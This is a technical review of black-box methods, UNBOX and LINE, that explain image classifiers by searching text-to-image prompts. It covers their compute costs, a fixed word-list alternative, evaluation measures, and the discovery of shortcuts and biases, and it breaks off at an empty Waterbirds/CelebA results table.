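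Testing the finalists on new pictures from the same text-to-image model removes the effect of lucky pictures but not the model's biases, such as nearly always putting huskies in snow. Similarly, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes how a flawed predictive model still biases the evaluation of decisions when separate data is used to choose and evaluate them. Such bias is another reason to redraw the finalists with a second text-to-image model.

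It's less clear that careful checking during the search improves the final results. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and none reliably beat simply keeping whatever scored better. For UNBOX, this suggests accepting some noise during the search and using the extra pictures at the end, although nobody seems to have tested that on image classifiers.

### How many descriptions to keep

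UNBOX returns up to five words, while LINE returns one label. A single label is easier to read, but it can hide how close the choice was. For one neuron in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Zaigrajew and colleagues report scores of 2.66 for "french horn" and 2.57 for "safety pin". With five pictures per label, that order could easily be due to luck, and an auditor who saw only "french horn" would miss a clue that the neuron may respond to something like thin curved metal. LINE's summary for this neuron was about curved shapes and scored 0.28, so the guess about curved metal would need its own test.

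More labels don't always add information. For another neuron, "marsh bird species" scored 2.27, "dowitcher", a kind of wading bird, scored 2.24, and "marsh bird" scored 2.22. Zaigrajew and colleagues decided against combining the top three concepts in their main method because the result can be too complicated or consist of synonyms. UNBOX's five words could have the same problem if they included "husky", "huskies" and "malamute" but not "snow".

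A better approach would be to group words with similar meanings after rescoring, keep the best word from each group, and drop the groups that score clearly worse than the leaders. The number of words would then depend on the class. Each word should be reported with its mean score, the spread of its scores and the number of new pictures behind them. For the dog sled class, "sled" might score 0.85 with little variation and "snow" 0.30 with a lot. The high scores for "snow" might come from pictures in which the generator had added a sled, so those pictures would be worth checking.

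## What the search costs, and when a fixed word list is cheaper

Rescoring 50 finalists with five new pictures each takes 250 pictures, a small addition to a search that can run for 1,000 steps. The searches themselves take more computation, because UNBOX has to run a new one for every class. An auditor who wants to cover many classes may do better to generate pictures for a long, fixed list of words once and look up every class in the results.

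### The cost of an UNBOX search

Carnemolla and colleagues ran UNBOX on two Nvidia H100 AI processors. One generated the images and ran the classifier, and the other ran the language model. Each step took about 15 seconds, so searching a class for all 1,000 steps takes about 4.2 hours. Searching 1,000 such classes one after another would take about 174 days.

Those totals are upper bounds, because ten hits in a row can end a search after as little as two and a half minutes. Carnemolla and colleagues don't report the typical number of steps or the share of classes that meet the stopping rule, saying only that UNBOX finds stable descriptions "for the majority of classes".

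The missing share matters because failed searches take the most steps. Suppose 90% of classes finish in 100 steps on average and the other 10% run to the 1,000-step limit. The average is then 190 steps, and a thousand classes take 33 days, with more than half of that time spent on failed searches. If every successful search finished within 300 steps, lowering the limit to 300 would reduce the total to 21 days without losing any successful searches.

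The single-word tests need more pictures, and it isn't clear whether the 15 seconds include them. If 300 descriptions in a full search score at least 0.01, and each has six meaningful words, the tests need another 1,800 pictures. Some words will come up repeatedly, so storing their scores would reduce that number.

An auditor who pays a service for each picture it classifies should estimate the number of pictures before the running time. The search in this example sends 2,800 pictures to the classifier, so a thousand such searches would send 2.8 million.

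Carnemolla and colleagues don't report how the 15 seconds are split between the two language model calls and the one picture. The calls probably take most of the time, because the language model has about 120 billion parameters and the picture takes a single diffusion step. If so, drawing five pictures per description would make the scores much less noisy and add little to the running time, but it would multiply the number of billed queries by about five.

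Each of the two processors also sits idle for part of each step, because the language model needs the score before it can write a new description, which the image generator needs before it can draw. The 174-day figure assumes one search at a time, and running several classes at once on the same two processors would use some of that idle time.

### The cost of a LINE search

LINE takes 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, depending on the network and the processor. Zaigrajew and colleagues timed each part of the program on 50 neurons of a ResNet50, using an H100. Generating images took 88% of the time, proposing descriptions with the language model took 8%, and running the images through the network took 0.4%.

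Each neuron needs 105 pictures, five for each of the ten starting concepts, the ten proposals and the summary. Drawing the pictures for 50 neurons took 6.34 hours, or about 4.3 seconds per picture. Labelling all 2,048 neurons in the layer that LINE examined in this network would take about 12 days at the measured speed.

To save time, Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend running fewer rounds or using a smaller, faster image generator. The faster generator should save more, because it speeds up the generation of all 105 pictures, while cutting the rounds from ten to five removes only 25 of them.

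Reusing pictures would also reduce the number that LINE has to generate. LINE fixes its seeds, so "dumbbell" gets the same five pictures for every neuron. Generating pictures for all 1,000 class names once would take 5,000 pictures, but the program would no longer need to generate 50 starting pictures for each neuron. This would reduce the total after 100 neurons, or sooner if the program generated the pictures for each name only when it first needed them.

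### Drawing a whole list once

The simplest rival to the search takes this reuse further and drops the language model:

1. Take a fixed list of N words.
2. Draw each word n times with different seeds.
3. Send every picture to the classifier and keep all the probabilities it returns.
4. For each class, average the probabilities for each word and sort the words.

The result is a table with one row per word and one column per class. The entry for word w and class j is

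$$M_{wj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\big(G(w, \text{seed}_i)\big)_j$$

The classifier scores a picture of a husky for every class, including dog sled, snorkel and daisy. UNBOX uses only one of these scores. The fixed word list method uses them all, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of classes.

A list of 20,000 words with five pictures each needs Nn = 100,000 pictures. If a search uses T pictures per class, C classes cost CT, and the two methods cost the same when

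$$C = \frac{Nn}{T}$$

For a search that uses 1,000 pictures per class, the break-even point is 100 classes. The table gives the break-even point for other cases. The last row uses an invented figure of 1,800 pictures for word tests.

| Search | Pictures per target | Break-even, one picture per word | Break-even, five pictures per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 105 | 190 neurons | 952 neurons |
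| UNBOX, 200 steps | 200 | 100 classes | 500 classes |
| UNBOX, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 20 classes | 100 classes |
| UNBOX, 1,000 steps with word tests | 2,800 | 7 classes | 36 classes |

For one or two classes, the search needs far fewer pictures than a fixed word list. For all thousand ImageNet classes, the list needs fewer, unless the search averages under 100 pictures per class.

These break-even points are based on the number of pictures. Measured in hours, the list does better because it makes no calls to a language model. One picture can't take longer than the whole 15-second step, so the break-even point for full-length searches is at most 100 classes. If a picture took one second, the list would take 28 hours, about as long as seven full searches. At the 4.3 seconds per picture in LINE's timings, it would take five days.

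When the owner of a classifier releases a new version, the auditor can send it the same 100,000 stored pictures and see which words have gained or lost probability for each class. With UNBOX, the auditor would have to repeat the search, because its descriptions depend on the old classifier's scores.

A list also works better when a service hides low scores because, unlike the search, it doesn't need small rises in probability to guide it. Even if the service returned only its top label, the auditor could still count how many of a word's five pictures received each label.

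The main difficulty with a fixed word list is its length. Carnemolla and colleagues compared UNBOX with two methods that label neurons from fixed vocabularies, using 20,000 words for CLIP-Dissect and 80,000 for WWW. Drawing each of 80,000 words five times would take 400,000 pictures. Drawing each word once, and then redrawing only the words that score well for some class, would take fewer. One bad picture could then rule out a good word, but a word that matters will often have near-synonyms on the list.

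Many of the words will be irrelevant to every class the auditor cares about, so it would help to discard them before drawing any images. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this for a related problem in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on that teaches an image generator to draw something new, such as a particular person, and their program tries to identify what that is. It estimates from the adapter's weights how strongly a prompt will engage the adapter. It searches using only this estimate, in three runs of 100 generations with 48 prompts each, and draws images only for a shortlist of prompts.

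An auditor can't read the weights of a closed classifier, so scoring a word requires generating pictures of it and running them through the classifier. The auditor could save paid queries by running the pictures through an open classifier first and sending only the promising ones to the closed classifier. But this would tend to remove cues that only the closed classifier responds to, and those may be what the auditor most wants to find.

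### What a list misses

A list of single words can't contain "people in winter clothing", and adding combinations quickly becomes impractical. A list of 20,000 words has about 200 million possible pairs, and generating one image for each pair at LINE's speed would take about 27 years on one H100.

A more practical approach is to combine only the best words for each class. Twenty words make 190 pairs, and five pictures per pair make 950 pictures, about as many as a full UNBOX search without its word tests. This would find the pair "huskies" and "snow" if each word scored reasonably well alone. It would miss a pair whose words both score poorly alone, though a language model might still guess such a pair from its general knowledge of which things appear together.

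Context is a harder problem because the generator will probably draw "snorkel" with water. The language model can separate the snorkel from the water by writing "a snorkel on a kitchen table".

An auditor who knows the class name could instead list settings and generate pictures of the object in each one. Because every picture contains that object, the set is of little use for other classes. With 500 settings and five pictures of each, every class needs 2,500 pictures, more than the 1,000 steps of a full search. A fixed list is therefore least efficient for testing shortcuts one class at a time, and it would still miss any setting left off it.

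As published, however, UNBOX makes little use of this advantage. It returns five single words, each scored separately. Scoring a fixed list that contained those words would have tested them in the same way, along with thousands of others. Apart from random variation in the generated pictures, UNBOX could return a higher-scoring word only if the list lacked it. The case for the search would be stronger if UNBOX also returned its best full descriptions, rescored on new pictures.

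### What LINE's results suggest

Neither paper compares a search with a fixed list at the same number of queries. The closest evidence is where LINE's final labels come from. The language model's proposals, including the summary, supply the final label for 25% of neurons on average, and at most 44%, while the starting list supplies the rest.

The difference per concept is larger. If the five names chosen with photographs account for nearly all of the other 75%, each has about a 15% chance of winning, compared with about 2% for each of the 11 proposals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those five names are already the best of 1,000, but it shows how hard it is for a small language model to improve on a well-sorted list.

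Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.90 for the best starting concept and 0.95 for the full search.

The full search also generated 105 pictures per neuron, compared with 50 for the starting list. A fair comparison would use the other 55 to test the next 11 names in the photograph ranking. Some of those names would probably score higher than the first five, since a name's rank on photographs won't exactly match its rank on generated pictures. The gain of 0.05 therefore probably overstates the language model's advantage over a slightly longer list.

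The content of the list matters too. On the two networks trained on Places365 scenes, the best starting concept averaged an AUC of 0.87 on one and 0.88 on the other, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.89 on both. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match the photographs that activate a neuron with the 20,000 most common English words, so it needs neither a search nor generated pictures. Object names may be a poor vocabulary for a network that learned to recognise places.

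LINE's search then overtook CLIP-Dissect on both networks, scoring 0.93 and 0.94. But on the ResNet18, its lead in mean activation difference (MAD), 3.77 against 3.63, was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). CLIP-Dissect can't be used on a closed classifier because it needs activations, but its results suggest that a long general word list covers many of the relevant concepts.

### A shorter starting list

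Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested shorter starting lists. They kept a random 20% or 10% of the 1,000 class names and ran the usual ten rounds on 50 neurons from each of six networks. The table averages their results over the six networks.

| Names available at the start | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 3.78 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 2.92 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 2.64 |

With fewer names available, the language model supplied more of the winning labels, up to 58%. This made up for only part of the loss, and the MAD still fell by 30%. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe LINE as robust "even under severe computational budgets" and emphasise the small fall in AUC, but the AUC tends to saturate. A shorter list also saves almost no computing time, because running the network takes up so little of it.

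A more useful comparison is between a good list without a search and a poor list with one. The best starting concept from all 1,000 names had a MAD of 3.01, which was 81% of the full method's score on the same neurons. On a different sample of neurons, a ten-round search reached 77% of the full method's score when it started from 200 names and 70% when it started from 100. By MAD, removing four fifths of the list lowered the score slightly more than removing the search. But the search did slightly better on AUC, and the samples differed, so the gap between 81% and 77% could be due to chance.

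This result depends on the photographs, which let LINE sort 1,000 names without generating pictures of them. UNBOX would have to generate pictures to do the same sorting.

### Testing the two at equal cost

The 30 ImageNet classes in UNBOX's main experiment would make a good test of a fixed word list. Thirty full searches use 30,000 pictures, not counting the word tests. With the same number, a program could draw one picture of each of 20,000 words and have 10,000 left over. For each class, it could then draw five more pictures of each of the best 66 words and return the top five words. If UNBOX stopped early on most classes, the list would have to be shorter to match the number of pictures UNBOX used.

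Combining the two methods would also be worth testing. An auditor could first generate one picture of each word on the list, then start each search from the best few words for that class instead of from "a picture of a random object". The search would skip much of the early guessing and could use its steps to try phrases and settings that the list can't cover. With 100 steps per class, a thousand classes would take 120,000 pictures, including those for the list, compared with a million for full-length searches from scratch. The figure of 100 steps is a guess and may be too low.

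## How closely the final words match the class

UNBOX's five final words seem to identify the right class name for about 19 of 30 ImageNet classes on a ResNet50, and for about 15 on a ViT-B/16. This is far better than chance and about as good as two methods that need the network's weights and a set of photographs. But none of the tests behind these figures uses the classifier's own predictions, so an auditor learns less about the classifier from them than it might seem.

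### The competing methods

Carnemolla and colleagues reused the 30 classes from their DEXTER experiments and ran both UNBOX and DEXTER three times. They also included CLIP-Dissect and WWW, the two methods that label neurons from fixed word lists. WWW also tries to show where a concept appears in a picture and why it mattered to the decision.

Neither of these methods produces five words for a class, so Carnemolla and colleagues combined the word for the class's own output with the words for four neurons in the last hidden layer. This may put both methods at a disadvantage. Suppose CLIP-Dissect labels the dog sled output "sled" and the four hidden neurons "fur", "rope", "snow" and "wheel". Only "sled" describes the class itself, whereas UNBOX picks all five of its words for their dog sled scores. Taking the five best words for the output neuron would have matched UNBOX's method more closely.

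The comparison with DEXTER isn't quite like for like either. DEXTER's main output is a report that a vision-language model writes from the generated images, but the tests use only the words. DEXTER also relies on BERT and Stable Diffusion, which are much older than the models in UNBOX, so some of UNBOX's lead may come from better components.

### Three tests of the words

The class-name test joins the five words into one text and uses T5-XL to compare it with the class names. T5-XL is a language model that can turn texts into vectors that are close together when the texts have similar meanings.

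For the caption test, Carnemolla and colleagues had LLaVA, a vision-language model, caption 100 training images of each class. They then compared UNBOX's words with the most frequent meaningful words in the captions. Captions for a snorkel class might often include "water" and "diver", so UNBOX can score well on this test with words for the typical surroundings as well as words for the object.

The photograph test uses the five words as a query and measures how well they fit ImageNet's validation photographs of the class.

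| Method | Class name, ResNet50 | Class name, ViT | Captions, ResNet50 | Captions, ViT | Photographs, ResNet50 | Photographs, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

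Carnemolla and colleagues describe the first two measures as similarities, but they also call the 0.64 an accuracy. Accuracy seems to be the right reading. Random words score 0.03, which is one in 30. All eight of CLIP-Dissect's and WWW's scores on these two measures are multiples of 1/30 after rounding, which would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of happening if the scores were ordinary similarities. The program probably compares each set of words with all 30 candidates and counts a success when the right one is closest.

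The paper doesn't define the measure for the photograph test. It probably works similarly, with a model such as CLIP matching each photograph to one of 30 sets of words. The true class names score 0.90 and the caption words 0.76.

Picking the right class from 30 is much easier than picking it from ImageNet's full list of a thousand. If only one of the 30 were a dog, the word "dog" would be enough to identify it, but the full list has more than a hundred breeds of dog.

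Thirty classes is also a small sample. The choice of classes alone gives a score near 0.6 a standard error of about 0.09, so UNBOX's lead of about one class over WWW on the ResNet50 class names could easily be due to chance. The comparisons are somewhat more reliable than that figure implies because every method was tested on the same classes, but measuring how much more would require class-by-class results.

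### Is UNBOX as good as methods with full access?

Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that UNBOX matches or surpasses the leading methods that use the network's internals. CLIP-Dissect does better than UNBOX on all three tests for the ResNet50 and worse on all three for the ViT. The average of the six scores is 0.55 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.53 for UNBOX and 0.50 for WWW. "Competitive" seems a fair description of UNBOX, which is impressive for a method that uses only probabilities. But an auditor with full access to a ResNet50 would do better with CLIP-Dissect.

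CLIP-Dissect's poor results on the ViT probably aren't due only to how Carnemolla and colleagues adapted it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested it on hidden neurons for their LINE paper, its AUC was 0.87 on a ResNet50 and 0.74 on a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. Its word for the ViT's class output might still be good, since the poor results could come from weak labels for the four hidden neurons in the set of five.

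The photograph test gives the least support for parity. Carnemolla and colleagues say that UNBOX nearly closes the gap with WWW on the ResNet50, where it scores 0.56 against 0.66. They don't comment on the wider gap on the ViT, where it scores 0.43 against 0.63. They do say that UNBOX substantially outperforms CLIP-Dissect there, but that lead is 0.07, and UNBOX's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs.

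CLIP-Dissect and WWW had an unfair advantage over UNBOX on this test because they chose their words using the same validation photographs that were then used to score them. For this reason, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend finding explanations with one set of data and evaluating them with another. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so Carnemolla and colleagues could have given the two methods 25 of them and used the other 25 for the test. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the photograph test whether UNBOX is really behind.

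WWW's results on the ViT also cast doubt on the tests that compare texts. Its words fit the photographs better than any other method's, yet they match only 12 of the 30 class names and 8 of the 30 sets of caption words. Evidently, some words can describe a class well without resembling the expected text. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise the use of such tests on hidden neurons, arguing that a neuron may have no single correct description because it can respond to several unrelated things or to a pattern that has no name. A class output has an official name, but the classifier can still rely on an equally mixed set of cues to recognise the class.

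### What the caption test adds

UNBOX scores almost the same on the captions as on the class names, while WWW drops from 0.60 to 0.43 on the ResNet50 and from 0.40 to 0.27 on the ViT. UNBOX's words may therefore capture more of what usually surrounds the object. Carnemolla and colleagues go further and say that the words reflect the classifier's training data rather than just being plausible.

The test can't establish that. A language model that had never received a score from the classifier could still associate a snorkel with divers, masks and the sea. One could check how much this matters by giving gpt-oss:120b the class names, asking for five words that go with each, and running the caption test on its answers. If they scored 0.63 or more, the test couldn't show whether the words reflect evidence from the classifier or general knowledge.

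The same problem affects the other two tests. They score the words against a class name or photographs that people have labelled, without using the classifier. If a classifier had learned to recognise snorkels only by the water, "sea" and "waves" would be accurate words for it but might still fail the class-name test. Carnemolla and colleagues likewise suggest that low scores may reveal a biased classifier. But a bad search would also produce low scores, and there is no way to tell from these tests which is the cause.

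### No test with people

Carnemolla and colleagues list a human validation among UNBOX's contributions and say it showed that the words were accurate and meaningful. The April 2026 version of the paper doesn't describe such a study or report any results from one.

Carnemolla and colleagues ran a study of this kind for DEXTER. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer alongside heatmaps marking the parts of real photographs that mattered to the classifier. The participants judged whether the pictures resembled the marked parts in shape, texture or colour, in meaning or context, or not at all. DEXTER did better on meaning and context, and DiffExplainer on shape, texture and colour. Participants chose "not at all" less often for DEXTER.

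That study was about pictures, so it can't replace a test of UNBOX's words. A useful test would show people the five words and a new photograph, then ask them to predict whether the classifier will assign it to the target class. A second group would get only the class name and the photograph. If the first group's predictions were no better, the words would have added nothing for someone who already knew the class name.

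### When the class already has a name

Carnemolla and colleagues assume an outsider who doesn't know what the classes are, but services such as Rekognition return class names with their scores. If an auditor of such a service runs the search on the snorkel class and it ends with "snorkel", the search has found a name the service already provides.

The class-name test is still a useful check on the method, because a search that can't find a snorkel when snorkels work well is unlikely to find a subtler cue. But the test doesn't measure what this auditor wants to know. Suppose one search returns "snorkel", "snorkeling", "snorkels", "diver" and "mask", and another returns "snorkel", "reef", "waves", "turtle" and "sea". Both would probably pass, but only the second would give the auditor a reason to test the classifier on a snorkel in a kitchen. A more relevant measure would ignore the class name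 and its close synonyms and score only the remaining words.

Naming an output is more useful when the official name is missing or vague. A company may inherit a classifier whose outputs have only numbers, or a moderation service may have a category called "unsafe". An auditor can learn little from that name about whether the category includes kitchen knives, surgery or beachwear. Here a search that identified half the outputs would help, especially if it also indicated which identifications were likely to be correct. UNBOX's published results include no measure of confidence for each class, though rescoring the words on new pictures would provide one.

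### LINE's results on CoSy

Hidden neurons have no official names, so Zaigrajew and colleagues used the CoSy benchmark, which compares a neuron's activations on generated pictures and real photographs. They labelled 100 neurons in each of six combinations of network and training data. LINE's average AUC was 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). INVERT looks for the label whose photographs the neuron's activations best separate from the rest. DnD captions cropped parts of strongly activating photographs and has a language model summarise the captions.

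LINE's lead was largest on the two vision transformers, where it scored 0.94 on both and the best competitor scored 0.79 on one and 0.76 on the other. The lead was smallest on the two networks trained on Places365 scenes. LINE's advantage in AUC was statistically significant against every competitor in all six cases.

The choice of vocabulary probably helped LINE. The CoSy researchers had added the class names from ImageNet and Places365 to the word lists of LINE's competitors. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed these names so that each method would use its default list, but LINE's default list consists of ImageNet's class names. CLIP-Dissect chooses from common single words, which is why it labelled one neuron "bridging" where LINE found "suspension bridge". The best name on LINE's starting list already averaged 0.90, so slightly more than half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect existed before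 the language model proposed anything.

### Labels that are too narrow

A more serious objection is that CoSy can't detect a label that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on dogs and cats but not on bears, monkeys or flamingos. The right label is "pet", while "animal" is too broad and "dog" is too narrow, so a good measure should give "pet" the highest score.

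Under CoSy, "pet" and "dog" would score the same, because every generated picture of a pet or a dog activates the neuron and the control photographs are the same for both labels. If the neuron responds slightly more strongly to dogs than to cats, "dog" will score higher than "pet". "Animal" would score lower, because some of its pictures would show bears and monkeys.

The problem remains with labelled photographs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show pets, and the neuron's activation is 1 on each of those and 0 on the rest. The table compares three labels, including a narrow one that fits only 50 of the pet photographs and a broad one that fits all 100 plus 100 other photographs. The mean difference is the neuron's average activation on the photographs that fit the label minus its average on the others.

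| Label | Mean difference | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too narrow | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.71 |
| Too broad | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The narrow label misses half of what the neuron responds to, but the mean difference and the AUC hardly fall. The missed pets count as ordinary photographs, and 50 active photographs among 9,950 barely change either measure. Correlation drops sharply because it also depends on whether the label accounts for all the activity.

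Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for 18 measures. One removes half of the correct labels at random, and the other doubles their number by adding random photographs or texts. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably in both checks for more than 90% of neurons, both real and idealised. When labels were removed, CoSy's version of the AUC fell for only 53% of real neurons and the mean activation difference (MAD) for 60%, while correlation fell for 99%. All three did well on the check that adds labels.

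They also tried the measures on neurons whose correct concept is already known, such as the outputs of a classifier. They scored every neuron with correct and incorrect labels and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives nearly 0, correlation reached 0.88, CoSy's AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70. Two of the three researchers had developed CLIP-Dissect, one of LINE's competitors, but the reasoning and arithmetic are still sound.

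LINE's search has the same weakness as the benchmark. It looks for the label whose generated pictures activate the neuron most strongly, so a narrow label that produces especially strong activations will beat a correct, broader one. For a neuron in the DINOv3 network, LINE chose "hen" and CLIP-Dissect chose "chicken", with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95. Zaigrajew and colleagues count "hen" as the more precise answer, but if the neuron responds equally to cockerels, "chicken" is the better label. LINE's second-best concept for this neuron was "feather boa", which scored nearly as high as "hen", so even "chicken" may be too narrow.

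### Correlation on real photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of CoSy's measures passes both checks. They therefore added the test on real photographs, which correlates SigLIP's ratings of a label with the neuron's activations. LINE has the highest average, and they conclude that its labels match the full range of a neuron's activity.

The overall correlation between a label and its neuron's activation is 0.047, which means that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. The paper's table lists the score as 0.47, but the caption states that the values are in units of 0.1. This must be the right reading, because a variant of LINE with three concepts per label has an entry of 1.11 in the same units, and no correlation can exceed 1.

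The score of 0.047 is less bad than it sounds, since even a perfect label might score low. Suppose a neuron responds only to one ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1% of the validation photographs, and SigLIP rates those photographs five standard deviations above the rest. The correlation would still be only about 0.16, because the ratings also vary among the other 99.9%, to which the neuron doesn't respond. To interpret 0.047, we would need the scores of random labels and of labels known to be correct, and Zaigrajew and colleagues report neither.

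The ranking of the methods is also less clear than it looks from the overall averages. DnD's published code has a bug that affects vision transformers, so the table lists their results separately.

| Average correlation | LINE | DnD | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNets | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Two vision transformers | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| All six | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

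On the networks where DnD worked properly, it did about as well as LINE, and it was clearly ahead on both Places365 networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't expect fixing the bug to close the gap between the two methods. They are probably right about the AUC, since LINE leads DnD on the ResNets by 0.95 to 0.83, but LINE has no lead in correlation on those networks.

DnD's mixed results fit the criticism of CoSy. It tends to write broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures", which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute to its use of cropped images. Pictures generated from a broad description vary a lot, and some won't show what the neuron responds to, which lowers the AUC. Correlation, however, is higher when a description covers more of the neuron's activity. LINE's lead over DnD on CoSy may therefore partly reflect a bias toward narrow labels.

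### Testing in both directions

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated pictures with real photographs. The generated pictures show how often the label's concept activates the neuron, which is called precision. The photographs show how many of the neuron's strong activations the label covers, which is called recall. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

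This would suit UNBOX well because it needs only the classifier's outputs and a large collection of photographs, which don't have to come from the training data. For the dog sled class, an auditor could generate pictures from each description and count how many the classifier labels as dog sleds. The auditor would then run the classifier on the photographs, keep the ones it labels as dog sleds, and have a person or a vision-language model count how many fit the description.

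Suppose "snow" has a precision of 5%, because snow alone rarely produces the label, and a recall of 95%, because snow is in nearly all the photographs. Its F1 score would be about 0.10. "Huskies pulling a sled", with a precision of 95% and a recall of 60%, would score 0.74. The 40% of photographs it misses would be the most useful result for the auditor, since they show what else the classifier accepts as a dog sled.

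## Shortcuts and biases the search has found

An auditor most wants to find words that score well without describing the object, such as "waves" for the snorkel class. Carnemolla and colleagues give six examples from UNBOX, three for each classifier they tested.

| Classifier | Class | What raised its probability |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | snorkel | water, waves and marine animals |
| ResNet50 | baseball player | outdoor sport in general, with some confusion with soccer |
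| ResNet50 | daisy | the vegetation around the flower |
| ViT-B/16 | space bar | typing scenes, whether or not the key is visible |
| ViT-B/16 | horizontal bar | straight edges, including those of unrelated objects |
| ViT-B/16 | library | classrooms, notice boards and similar interiors |

Photographs of a space bar usually show the rest of the keyboard and often somebody's hands. But ImageNet has a separate class for computer keyboards, which would be a better label for most typing scenes.

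Carnemolla and colleagues call the examples representative, but they don't say how many of their 30 classes produced similar ones. They chose half of those classes because earlier research had found misleading cues in them. The examples therefore can't show how common shortcuts are, or how often UNBOX misses one. Counting how many of the 15 known cues appeared among the final words would have been more informative.

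The examples also come with heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a class's score. For the horizontal bar class, the maps often mark the edge of another object with a similar shape. Grad-CAM needs gradients, so an outsider who can only query the classifier would have just the words and pictures. They might suspect from those that the water in a snorkel picture mattered, but would find it hard to notice that the edge of a table did. They could make a rough map by covering one patch of the picture at a time and recording how far the probability falls. With a seven-by-seven grid, this takes 49 extra queries per picture.

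Researchers can also decide which classes to examine first by generating images from the plain class name and counting how many the classifier recognises, which requires no language model or search. In the DEXTER experiments, Carnemolla and colleagues found a rate of 86% for the 15 classes without known misleading cues, twice the rate for the other 15. A low rate may mean that the classifier depends on something the generator tends to leave out, or that the generator draws the object badly. The rates varied widely between classes, so this is only a rough guide.

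### Features that people have judged

The labels for those two groups of classes come from Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people judged what a classifier's hidden units respond to. The classifier is RobustResNet50, a ResNet50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. For each class, the dataset labels each of the five most active features in the last hidden layer as either core (belonging to the object) or spurious. All five features for the dog sled class are spurious, and Carnemolla and colleagues point out that none of them includes a sled.

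Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same dataset to compare LINE with DEXTER and DiffExplainer. For their main example, the bathing cap class, they took the five features most associated with bias and used each method to search for pictures that would activate each feature. Across their examples, LINE's pictures activated the features more strongly on average than DEXTER's, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DiffExplainer's high activations to visual noise that gradients can exploit, and LINE's pictures do look more natural.

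LINE did worse on some features, including one labelled "graduation attire". Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that this feature is hard to describe and that none of the ImageNet names on the starting list was related to it. The second explanation is odd if the feature responds to graduation clothes, because ImageNet has classes for mortarboards and academic gowns. It seems more likely that the feature responds to something else and "graduation attire" was the best description LINE found.

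The comparison shows that LINE can produce readable pictures for a known spurious feature without using gradients. It doesn't show that LINE can discover which features are spurious, because the researchers chose neurons whose features people had already judged to be spurious. Activation is also an indirect measure of success here. It would have been more useful to ask people whether LINE's words matched what they saw in the photographs that activate each feature.

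### Backgrounds in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA

UNBOX's main numerical test of bias discovery uses two datasets in which the misleading cue is known. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but the rest appear on the opposite background. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell blond people from everyone else. Few of the blond people are men, so a classifier can do well by relying partly on gender.

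Average accuracy hides this kind of problem. If a classifier is right on only half the photographs in a group that makes up 5% of the data, but on 98% of the rest, its average accuracy is still 95.6%. The usual measure for these datasets is therefore worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

Carnemolla and colleagues changed UNBOX for this test because they expected the ordinary search to average out cues that matter only for some pictures. The full procedure has six steps:

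1. The search starts from a description that names the domain, such as "a picture of a bird".
2. It uses the higher threshold of 0.9, both for the intensity and for saving a description.
3. Whenever a picture gets a high probability for the target class, LLaVA, the vision-language model from the caption test, lists five details that it shows.
4. The program collects the details from the whole search and ranks them by how often they occur.
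5. CLIP compares the top details for each class with the training photographs. A photograph that fits the other class's details better goes into a conflict group.
6. A program trains a new classifier on these groups with a method called group DRO, short for "distributionally robust optimization".

This produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. In step 5, a duck photographed in a forest should fit "branch" better than "water", so it would go into the conflict group for waterbirds.

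Ordinary training minimises the average error over all photographs, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO instead minimises the average error of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, g for a group with n_g photographs, and ℓ for the error on one photograph x_i with label y_i. If the classifier does badly on ducks in forests, training has to reduce its error on them even when they make up only 1% of the data.

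The table gives results in per cent. The second row shows group DRO trained with the true groups, and the rows below show methods that must infer the groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
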